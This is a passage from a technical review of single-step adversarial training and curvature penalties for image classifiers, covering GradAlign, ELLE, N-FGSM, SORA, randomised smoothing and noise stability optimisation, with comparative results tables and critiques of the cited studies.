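δ = ε·∇ℓ(x + δ) / ‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖.

In other words, it points along the gradient measured at its own far end. A single-step attack uses the gradient at the near end instead, so it is exact when the two gradients point the same way. If they don't, the attacker can put each new δ back into the right-hand side, and this repetition converges if

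2ε·‖H‖/‖g‖ < 1.

The ratio ‖H‖/‖g‖ is the normalised curvature that Srinivas and colleagues tried to lower. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an average value of 63.79, which puts the left-hand side of the condition at about 12.8 for their budget of 0.1. That network was fairly robust, so the condition is far stricter than necessary for training. The comparison of two gradient directions is still useful because it leads to the best-known remedy.

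### Penalties that keep the loss straight

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020. It adds the following penalty to single-step training with a random start:

λ·(1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))),

where η is uniform noise within the budget and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. A lemma that Teymourian and colleagues prove for a related measure shows what the penalty controls. For small noise,

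1 − cos ≈ ½·‖(Hη)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²,

where (Hη)⊥ is the part of Hη perpendicular to the gradient. GradAlign is therefore a penalty on curvature relative to slope. If the gradient is (3, 4) at the picture and (4, 3) nearby, the cosine is 0.96. If it is (6, 8) nearby, the cosine is 1 and GradAlign charges nothing, though CURE would charge 25 for the same change. That suits single-step training, because an FGSM step needs the right direction and doesn't care how long the gradient is. It also means that a network can't satisfy GradAlign by shrinking all its gradients, which was a possible loophole in CURE.

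GradAlign's training loss contains both of the gradients it compares, so it needs double backpropagation. Its measured training times are 2.5 to 2.8 times those of FGSM, equivalent to five or six gradients per update. Teymourian and colleagues list it at three forward and two backward passes, which makes the overhead look small because their count ignores the extra computation graph.

ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids input gradients in its penalty. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a third point c on the line between them, a fraction t of the way from a to b. It then penalises

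[ℓ(c) − (1 − t)·ℓ(a) − t·ℓ(b)]².

This is zero for a linear loss. For a quadratic loss, the bracket equals −½t(1 − t)·dᵀHd, where d = b − a, so ELLE measures curvature along a random direction from three values of the loss. The three points need ordinary forward passes, and running them as one batch of triple size saves time but roughly triples memory use. Random directions also tend to miss the worst curvature, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measurements of the linear error showed.

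SEAT, the local linearisation method of Li and Yu, penalises half the linear error from LLR, measured at an adversarial perturbation found in one step instead of several. The attack step aims to increase the sum of this error and a margin between logits, so it also favours perturbations where the loss is far from linear. The penalty contains an input gradient, so an exact update would need double backpropagation here too. Yet Li and Yu report 1.5 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. Such a short time is hard to explain unless their code treats the gradient as a constant.

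Their theory is shaky because it bounds the linear error by assuming that the higher-order terms are negligible, which stops being true in a collapse. One step also relies on ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁/√n, when the correct inequality is ‖g‖₂ ≥ ‖g‖₁/√n. The experiments are better, though the 45.8% under AutoAttack reported above for this method includes a second ingredient, flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. The linearity penalty alone gave 44.3%, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign on the same PreActResNet-18. Its lead over GradAlign had been nearly three points under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, so most of it disappeared under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack.

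Li and Yu also claim to match the robustness of ten-step training with 3% of the computation. Most of that saving comes from faster passes through the data, each of which took about 11% as long as a pass of the ten-step baseline. The rest comes from training for 30 passes instead of the baseline's 100.

### Noise, and a different norm

Other remedies change the step rather than the loss function. Wong and colleagues started from a random point within the budget, took a step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result to fit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed this method's partial success to the clipping, which makes the perturbation shorter on average. The perturbation's root-mean-square size per pixel value works out to about 0.89ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

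That explanation does not cover N-FGSM, the version by de Jorge and colleagues (2022). N-FGSM draws its noise from twice the budget, takes a step of ε from there and does not clip the total:

x′ = x + η + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x + η)), with each entry of η between −2ε and 2ε.

In N-FGSM, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε, with a root-mean-square change of about 1.5ε. N-FGSM therefore trains on larger perturbations than FGSM. It uses the same two forward and two backward passes but resists the collapse better. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this resistance to the variety of the perturbations, which keeps the network from specialising in one distance. Noise can also act as a curvature penalty itself, as described in the next section.

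Mehouachi and Jabari use no noise in their basic method. They noticed that training under an ℓ∞ budget collapses while training under an ℓ2 budget does not, and built a family of steps between the two:

δ = ε·sign(g)·(|g|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The powers apply to each entry separately. For a gradient of (8, 1), the step is ε times:

| Norm | Step |
|---|---|
| p = 2 | (0.99, 0.12) |
| p = 4 | (0.98, 0.49) |
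| p = ∞, which is FGSM | (1, 1) |

FGSM gives the nearly irrelevant second entry as much weight as the first. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that this equal weighting is the problem when a gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration by the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which ranges from 1 for a gradient with a single nonzero entry to 3,072 for one spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Dividing the ratio by the number of pixel values and taking the square root gives the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector. The ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins.

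No fixed p works in every setting. Training eventually collapsed with p of 32 or more, while p of 2 or 4 kept it stable but gave only 20 to 40% accuracy under PGD-50. The method therefore chooses p separately for each image. It uses an approximation that aims to reduce the angle between the step and the gradient by a chosen fraction, set to 1% for the main CIFAR-10 results. This requires only a few sums over the already computed gradient.

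Lowering p shortens the step as well as changing its direction, which complicates the interpretation. In 3,072 dimensions, an FGSM step has a Euclidean length of about 55ε, while a step with p = 16 is at most 34ε long. A cleaner test of the concentration theory would rescale each step to FGSM's length and check whether training still worked.

### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Both Mehouachi and Jabari and Teymourian and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with three random seeds, and tested them with AutoAttack.

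| Method | Mehouachi and Jabari: clean | AutoAttack | Teymourian and colleagues: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% | 86.07% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 80.14% | 35.77% | 84.12% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% | 82.54% | 45.26% |
| Norm-based FGSM | 79.81% | 42.43% | – | – |
| GradAlign | – | – | 85.72% | 43.63% |
| ELLE | – | – | 54.71% | 16.89% |
| SORA | – | – | 83.44% | 44.96% |
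| PGD, 2 steps | – | – | 87.27% | 42.69% |
| PGD, 10 steps | – | – | 83.34% | 47.17% |

In the first study, the norm-based method beats N-FGSM by 0.8 points under attack, which is close to the variation between seeds, and by five points on clean images. But the N-FGSM baseline looks weak. In the second study, N-FGSM scored 3.6 points higher under attack and almost eight points higher on clean images with the same architecture. Its 45.26% under attack also exceeds the norm-based method's 42.43%. The case for the norm-based method is stronger at large perturbation budgets. At 16/255, its accuracy under attack was 25.89%, compared with 22.50% for N-FGSM.

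Results for random-start FGSM show how fragile these comparisons are. It stayed robust in all three of Mehouachi and Jabari's AutoAttack runs but in none of Teymourian and colleagues'. Mehouachi and Jabari also report 0.00% for it in a separate table of PGD results, with the same architecture and budget, so its robustness must depend on details of the training recipe.

The low mean for ELLE hides runs that failed outright. Teymourian and colleagues report that ELLE's penalty can reach values around 10²⁰ on WideResNets and overflow. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, it trained normally and kept 40.63% under AutoAttack, with 83.74% clean accuracy. GradAlign kept 42.49% there and random-start FGSM 42.48%. Where the random start does not collapse, then, aligning the gradients seems to add nothing. (All these figures are re-runs by Teymourian and colleagues and not the numbers from the original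 GradAlign and ELLE papers.)

Training times are easier to compare under a common protocol. Mehouachi and Jabari ran their method inside the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in 2026, and reprint the benchmark's results for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes at 8/255. Times are relative to FGSM.

| Method | Passes forward / backward | Time | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 69.17% | 37.28% |
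| Random-start FGSM | 2 / 2 | 0.95 | 77.66% | 43.09% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 0.97 | 78.59% | 47.77% |
| Norm-based FGSM | 2 / 2 | 1.02 | 82.18% | 46.77% |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 1.47 | 77.78% | 32.46% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 2.81 | 79.39% | 47.99% |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | not listed | 3.52 | 82.36% | 50.49% |

FGSM scores above zero because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can date from before a collapse. N-FGSM comes within 0.2 points of GradAlign in about a third of the time. GradAlign is slow enough to remove most of the reason for single-step training, since multi-step training takes only a quarter longer than GradAlign and is 2.5 points more robust.

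ELLE's average again hides a failure. Its standard deviation over three seeds is 25 points under AutoAttack but only 9 under PGD-50. If two of the runs had similar accuracy, the third kept roughly 37% accuracy under PGD-50 and almost none under AutoAttack, which would be gradient masking.

The best single-step methods in the benchmark reach about 50%. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, these methods all start the step from a point other than the clean picture and penalise the difference between the logits at the start and end of the step. Adding both features to the norm-based method, which otherwise uses no noise, raised it to its best result, 49.62%, with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM.

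### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA (June 2026) to get curvature information with little extra computation. An FGSM update already computes the input gradient g at the start of the step. It also runs a backward pass from the end of the step to update the weights, and extending that pass by one more layer, to the input image, gives a second input gradient g′. SORA uses both gradients to choose the length of the next step.

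Let p be the sign of g. Moving a distance α along p changes a quadratic loss by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·pᵀHp.

If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The two gradients supply the unknown curvature, because pᵀg′ = ‖g‖₁ + α·pᵀHp. Substituting gives

α* = α / (1 − v), where v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁.

The ratio v compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If three-quarters of the slope remains after a step of α, the loss should peak at 4α. If the slope has not fallen, no peak can be predicted, and SORA takes the longest step allowed.

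SORA's implementation is further from second-order optimisation than its derivation. It replaces the α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 and caps α* at twice the perturbation budget. It averages v over recent batches and applies the result to a different batch, so every image gets the same upper limit on step size. It then draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and α*, in addition to using a random start.

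With those constants, the step stays at its cap of 16/255 unless v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, that happens only in a few early batches. SORA is then just another noise method, and its AutoAttack accuracy is within 0.3 points of N-FGSM's on three architectures. Changing the constant from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly affects its accuracy.

PathMNIST, a set of small pictures of colon tissue in nine classes, is a much harder test. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255:

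| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.62% | 50.70% |

Here, removing the adaptive step lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Setting the constant to 0.05, which makes the cap apply most of the time, lowered it almost as much, to 19.90%. That result also weakens the claim that SORA needs no tuning, since Teymourian and colleagues calibrated the constant on PathMNIST, the dataset where SORA's advantage is clearest. Halving N-FGSM's step also raised its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST, from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points.

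SORA's results elsewhere are mixed. It beat N-FGSM by three points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in a single run, but trailed it by 2.3 points on Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10. ELLE was five points more robust than SORA on PathMNIST with another architecture, SENet-18. Training with two PGD steps also beat SORA on PathMNIST with every architecture tested. It takes three forward and three backward passes, compared with two of each for SORA, so adding an attack step looks safer than using SORA on a dataset prone to collapse.

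### Is curvature the cause of the collapse?

By definition, a collapsed network resists FGSM but not PGD, which is possible only if its loss is not linear. It is still unclear whether the curvature comes first and causes the collapse, or whether something else changes the network and curves the loss as a result.

The timing gives weak support to the curvature explanation. SORA tracked PertAlign, the cosine between g and g′, during an FGSM run. It began to fall around update 3,775, as did GradAlign's cosine. Accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged around update 3,825, about an eighth of a pass through CIFAR-10 later. PertAlign is therefore a useful warning that requires no extra computation, but a hidden cause could easily change the gradients first and the accuracy shortly afterwards.

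Interventions are more informative, and Teymourian and colleagues' GradAlign runs provide one. They use the same attack as the random-start FGSM runs, so the penalty is the main difference between them. On the WideResNet, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 43.63%, so straightening the loss was enough to prevent the collapse in that setting. On CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, however, GradAlign averaged only 7.74%, and on PathMNIST none of five penalty weights gave more than 8.65% under PGD-10. Either the penalty failed to straighten the loss in those runs, or a loss that is straight along random directions can still be curved along the attack. The second explanation is plausible because GradAlign's cosine is usually higher than PertAlign.

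Sivashankar's 2021 experiments also suggest that local linearity may be sufficient to avoid the collapse but isn't necessary. If so, a collapse requires curvature, but curvature doesn't always cause one.

As a control for the norm-based method, Mehouachi and Jabari combined the noisy start and the logit penalty with an ordinary FGSM step. One of three seeds collapsed, and its validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16%. No seed collapsed with the norm-based step, so the shape or length of the step matters even with noise and a penalty. But the norm-based method did collapse late in training on CIFAR-100, with the setting tuned for CIFAR-10 in the benchmark. Concentrated gradients, like curvature, could be a cause of collapse or an early sign of it.

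Other explanations, proposed in 2026, involve a mechanism resembling a backdoor or a drift in the weights. A backdoor is a hidden signal that a network has learned to follow regardless of what else is in the picture. An FGSM perturbation could act as one because the attacker computes it from the correct label, so it may reveal that label. Some of Teymourian and colleagues' results are difficult to explain otherwise. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their FGSM-trained PreActResNet-18 classified 36.61% of clean pictures correctly and 88.21% of attacked ones, so the perturbations must have contained information about the label that the network did not get from the clean pictures.

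On this account, the loss is curved because the network has learned to read the label from the perturbation. The loss dips where this signal is complete and peaks before that point, where the signal is still too weak to use. This would also explain why varying the noise or the step length helps without any penalty on curvature, since both distort the signal. One could test the account by computing the perturbation from a wrong label and checking whether the collapsed network predicts that label.

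Weight drift is harder to separate from curvature as an explanation, because the loss can become more curved during training only if the weights change. Drift could cause the collapse by increasing curvature. To show that curvature is merely a by-product, an experiment would have to keep the loss linear along the attack direction while the weights drifted, and training would still have to fail.

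## Random noise as a substitute for second derivatives

Random noise, which single-step adversarial training uses to help an attack, can also act as a regulariser without any attack. Adding noise to the inputs or weights takes almost no computation, and the average loss over this noise depends on the curvature. Training on noisy copies therefore penalises curvature without computing a second derivative.

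### How averaging over noise yields the Hessian trace

Let u be a list of independent normal random numbers, one per coordinate of x, each with mean zero and variance σ². The second-order Taylor expansion at the noisy point is

ℓ(x + u) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀu + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ.

Averaging over u removes gᵀu, because each entry of u is positive as often as negative. As in the Hutchinson method, only the diagonal of the Hessian survives in the double sum, here multiplied by σ², the average of each uᵢ²:

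E ℓ(x + u) ≈ ℓ(x) + ½σ²·tr(H).

The third-order terms also average to zero, so the remaining error is of order σ⁴. For the curved loss from the first section, 0.2 + r + 5r², noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average from 0.2 to 0.25. The added 0.05 is exactly half the variance (0.01) times the second derivative (10). The formula holds for any symmetric, independent noise of equal variance, so the uniform noise in N-FGSM also acts as a mild trace penalty.

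The average also includes creases that the exact Hessian misses. The earlier function, which is flat up to 0.1 and then climbs with slope 10, has no curvature at zero, but Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises its average value there by 0.083.

### Average and worst directions

The trace of the input Hessian equals the average curvature over random directions multiplied by the number of input dimensions. Suppose the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 100 and 3,071 eigenvalues of zero. The average curvature is then 100/3,072, or about 0.03, but an attacker can choose the direction in which it is 100. The table shows how much curvature alone raises the loss for a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1.

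| Nonzero eigenvalues | Average over random directions | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00016 | 0.5 |
| 100 and −100 | 0 | 0.5 |

A rise of 0.5 brings a loss of 0.2 to 0.7, just above the 0.69 threshold for misclassification with two classes. In the first row, noise would have to be about 55 (√3,072) times as long as the attacker's perturbation to raise the loss as much on average. In the second row, the eigenvalues cancel, so noise doesn't change the average loss, even though the picture is just as easy to attack.

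The trace is a better target for weights than for pixels. Training brings the weights close to a minimum of the loss, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues to cancel the positive ones, so the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the trace. A training picture is generally not at a minimum of the loss with respect to its pixels, so its Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. An attacker also picks the worst change to the pixels, whereas no one picks the worst change to the weights when the aim is accuracy on unseen data.

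### Noise on the input penalises slopes

The classic result on input noise comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. For an output y and a target t, the squared error is ½(y − t)². Applying the trace formula to it shows that noise of variance σ² adds

½σ² Σᵢ [ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t)·∂²y/∂xᵢ² ].

The second part contains the network's curvature and can be negative, so using it directly as a penalty could reward ever more curvature. Bishop showed that it can be neglected at the minimum. Under squared error, the best output for a given x is the average of the targets that occur with that x, and noise shifts this optimum only by order σ². The average of y − t over the targets is therefore also of order σ², and the second part contributes only at order σ⁴. This leaves ½σ² times the squared slopes of the output, which is a standard Tikhonov smoothness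 penalty.

Bishop's result requires the noise to be small, with mean zero, equal variance in every input and no correlation between inputs. Bishop also assumes a very large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. Even then, the two training objectives agree only on where the minimum is, so training can take a different path on each. The paper is about generalisation and contains no experiments. Researchers began to study adversarial examples for neural networks almost two decades later.

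Bishop also derived a version for cross-entropy with sigmoid outputs. If p is such an output, the remaining penalty is

½σ² Σᵢ (∂p/∂xᵢ)² / (p(1 − p)).

The slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of its logit, so this equals ½σ²·p(1 − p) times the squared slopes of the logit. This is half the noise variance times the trace of the Gauss–Newton term from the section on exact penalties. A network can shrink it, as it can the exact penalty, by becoming overconfident. Larger noise makes this harder, because an overconfident network has a very large loss whenever it misclassifies a noisy picture.

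Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop for a general equivalence between training with Gaussian noise and penalising the squared gradient. They therefore expected their gradient penalty to give about as much robustness as randomised smoothing, a defence based on noise. This stretches Bishop's result, because his penalty contains the slopes of the network's outputs, as a Jacobian penalty does, rather than the gradient of the loss, which vanishes whenever the network fits the target. His result also assumes small noise, and the noise in randomised smoothing is far from small.

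### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used noise to build a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the picture. Let p be the probability of that class under the noise. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

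R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.32 when p is 0.9 and 0.58 when p is 0.99.

In the proof, an attacker shifts the picture by δ, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all classifiers that assign a share p of the original cloud to the top class, the one whose share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it needs neither derivatives nor smooth activations, and it covers every attack within the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that knowing p alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

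The guarantee is possible, even though random directions are much milder than the worst one, because the noise is so long. On a 224-by-224 colour picture, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a Euclidean length of about 97, nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. It still moves the picture by about 0.25 along any single direction, including the attacker's.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results, using the best noise level for each radius:

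| Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The 49% was measured on only 500 pictures, so its sampling error is about two points. The radii are also small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values shifts each by a third of a brightness level, while the usual ImageNet budget allows a shift of four levels.

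The base classifier f has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added the same noise during training. This adds almost no computation per update, but it means the method cannot simply be applied to a network that has already been trained. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy falls sharply when f has trained only on clean images.

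### The cost at prediction time

Smoothing avoids the extra computation that a curvature penalty adds to training, but it needs many more passes through the network for each prediction. No formula gives p for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to identify the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Predicting a class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure returned no answer for 12% of pictures. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%.

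The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives every copy the same class, the statistics support a radius of at most about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 1.5σ with 100.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures at this speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), the computation required has kept most studies to 1,000 pictures or fewer. *LipNeXt* also objects that the guarantee is probabilistic, so the procedure can occasionally certify a picture that is not robust.

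Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a second network, trained to predict from the clean picture how often f would choose each class under noise. They compare its predictions with sampled bounds on held-out pictures and find a margin δ at least as large as nearly all its overestimates. The certified radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the predicted probability of the top class. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy passes through f, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of the sampled version. The second network saves as much computation as its preparation required after about 100,000 predictions.

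The resulting guarantee is weaker against an attacker. It holds with high probability for pictures from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a picture that an attacker has already altered does not come from that distribution. In addition, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but the system's answers come from the second network, which might respond differently to an altered picture.

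Lin and colleagues instead approximate the network's features as a linear function of the noise, derive an approximate distribution for the class probabilities, and sample from it. This reduces the computation needed for certification almost tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, their confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling that distribution, not for the error in the linear approximation, which is a strong assumption. Noise of 0.25 corresponds to about 64 brightness levels, but Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the features of ordinary encoders typically departed from the linear prediction within a third of one level.

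### Noise on the weights

The same averaging argument applies to the weights W. If a network trains on the loss f at W + U, where U is fresh noise for each update, it minimises on average

F(W) ≈ f(W) + ½σ²·tr(H),

where H is now the weight Hessian. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, a paper they have since revised, first tried this plain version while fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-34. On three image datasets, Gaussian noise raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points over ordinary training.

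They suspected that the randomness of the noise was hiding the penalty. Take a single weight with gradient 1, curvature 10 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, close to the values they used. The change in loss is

f(W + U) − f(W) = U + 5U².

The first-order term U fluctuates by about 0.01. The second-order term, which contains the curvature, averages only 0.0005. Reducing the first-order fluctuation to that size would require averaging about 400 draws.

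Noise stability optimisation (NSO) evaluates f at both W + U and W − U for each random draw U. The first-order terms cancel, so the average of the two values is f(W) + 5U². One pair still gives a noisy estimate, with a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of about 0.0007, but two pairs are about as accurate as 400 single draws.

Each update has three steps:

1. Draw Gaussian noise U for all the weights.
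2. Compute the gradient of the loss at W + U and at W − U.
3. Average the two gradients and update W with the result.

Because the update uses gradients, the cancellation happens one derivative higher than in the example. The gradient at W + U contains the term HU, which averages to zero but is usually much larger than the penalty's contribution. Adding the gradient at W − U cancels this term. Each update takes two gradients, compared with one in ordinary training and two in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), or 2k gradients when averaging over k pairs. It needs no second derivatives or double backpropagation.

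The one-sided and two-sided versions minimise the same average loss F, so any advantage of the pair must come from smaller fluctuations. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared one pair with two independent draws, which take the same computation. The pair gave 3.6 points higher test accuracy on average and a 10.6% lower Hessian trace. The accuracy gain is surprisingly large, because NSO beat a single draw by only 2.4 points on average over three datasets in their main comparison, and a second draw should have narrowed that gap. A second pair added 1.2 points but doubled the computation.

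### What noise stability optimisation achieved

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on six image datasets. They compared NSO with SAM, four variants of SAM, and label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels. NSO used one pair per update, so it took as much computation as SAM and its variants. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Most accurate rival | NSO | Lowest trace among rivals | Trace with NSO |
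|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 2,352 | 1,728 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 7,382 | 5,244 |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 4,298 | 3,678 |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 3,174 | 2,958 |
| Indoor scenes | 76.7% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 3,014 | 2,737 |
| Retina disease | 62.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 12,068 | 10,970 |

Zhang and colleagues report that NSO was up to 2.4 points more accurate than its rivals, with a 15.8% lower trace and a 9.7% lower largest eigenvalue. The 15.8% is an average across datasets, measured against whichever rival had the lowest trace on each, which is a demanding comparison. The trace was about 43% lower on average than with ordinary training. The 2.4 points is more flattering, because it is close to the gap between NSO and the weakest variants of SAM. NSO's lead over the most accurate rival was between 0.5 and 1.1 points.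 The retina test set has only 250 pictures, so a lead of 1.1 points there amounts to fewer than three pictures.

Caltech-256 is an exception. Ordinary training reached 80.0% accuracy, 1.9 points above NSO, despite having the higher trace, at 3,674. Every other method also did worse than ordinary training, including label smoothing at 76.6%. Since label smoothing does not target flatness, the figure for ordinary training may come from a different setup or a misprint. If it is right, a large reduction in trace can coincide with worse generalisation.

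The gains were larger on language tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to answer commonsense questions gave 27.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 32.7% with SAM and 39.2% with NSO. On a second question set, accuracy was 68.9%, 71.1% and 75.2%. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch to match pictures with captions, NSO scored 0.6 points higher than SAM. These results all measure generalisation. The study includes no adversarial attack on the pictures, so it provides no evidence that NSO makes a network harder to fool.

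Zhang and colleagues also analyse matrix sensing, a simpler problem in which flatness can be shown to favour the right answer. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited set of measurements. Many matrices W give zero training loss. Among these, the Hessian trace is approximately proportional to the nuclear norm of WWᵀ (the sum of its singular values), and the true matrix has the smallest nuclear norm. Penalising the trace therefore selects the true matrix, up to a small error. In a simulation with 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5, ordinary gradient descent overfitted the measurements. Plain weight noise generalised better, and NSO came closest to the true matrix.

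### Penalising the trace directly

The trace penalty of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, estimates the same quantity with the Hutchinson method. The two approaches are closely related, because

f(W + U) + f(W − U) − 2f(W) ≈ UᵀHU.

NSO is in effect a finite-difference version of the Hutchinson estimator that uses Gaussian numbers instead of random signs. The direct Hutchinson estimator computes sᵀHs exactly, where s is the vector of random signs and H is the Hessian. It therefore has no first-order term to cancel, but differentiating the result requires third derivatives.

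The direct version also allows any penalty weight. In NSO the weight is ½σ², or 0.00005 at σ = 0.01. With the CIFAR-10 traces above, this weight adds about 0.21 to the loss after ordinary training and 0.09 after NSO. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, twenty times as large. To match it, NSO would need a σ of about 0.045, and the Taylor expansion may no longer be accurate for noise that large.

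Liu and colleagues' experiments also measure generalisation. When they trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch on CIFAR-100, penalising a random sample of the weights at a rate of 5% raised accuracy from 74.61% to 80.31%, compared with 79.38% for label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the fastest version reached 95.37%, no better than the 95.39% from MixUp, which trains on blends of two pictures and needs no second derivatives. On language models, the penalty lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 95.65 to 94.86 for one network and from 111.64 to 109.03 for another.

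Liu and colleagues' fastest version adds less training time than NSO, but only because it penalises a tiny share of the weights at each update. Neither study compares the two methods on the same network.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a lower trace makes a minimum less stable, which helps gradient descent leave poor solutions. Their penalty uses the signed trace, so it rewards negative eigenvalues as well as small positive ones.

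### Hessian-based bounds for fine-tuning

NSO builds on a theory of generalisation that its creators had begun a year earlier. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, bound the gap between a fine-tuned network's expected loss and its training loss by roughly

Σᵢ √( C·vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ / n ).

The sum runs over the layers. C is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and vᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to layer i. Hᵢ⁺ is that layer's weight Hessian with its negative eigenvalues set to zero, so that negative curvature cannot cancel positive curvature. The bound uses the largest value of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ over the data, so it depends on curvature only along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. That direction may be neither an average one nor the worst one. Replacing vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ with the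 larger quantity ‖vᵢ‖²·tr(Hᵢ⁺) gives a looser bound based on the trace. The bound in the NSO paper likewise grows with the square root of the trace and with the size of the region that contains the weights.

The proof depends on the noise-to-trace approximation, which Ju and colleagues tested by adding noise to fine-tuned ResNets 500 times at each noise level. They report a relative error within 3%, but this is a ratio of squared errors, so 3% corresponds to a typical error of about 17%. Individual errors can be much larger. On a ResNet-50 with noise of 0.01, the rise in loss predicted from the Hessian was 1.24, but the measured rise was 0.39. At 0.02, the predicted rise was 4.97 and the measured rise was 5.03.

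For a ResNet-50, the bound is 2.26 on CIFAR-10 and 7.23 on CIFAR-100, while the smallest earlier bounds in the comparison were about 1.6 million and 97 million. But guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred, so the new bound is barely informative on CIFAR-10 and uninformative on CIFAR-100. Computing it also requires the test images, not just the training images, and the theorem requires activations with smooth derivatives, which a standard ResNet with ReLU lacks. The bound is more useful for ranking methods, since it rose and fell with the measured gap between training and test loss across seven ways of fine-tuning.

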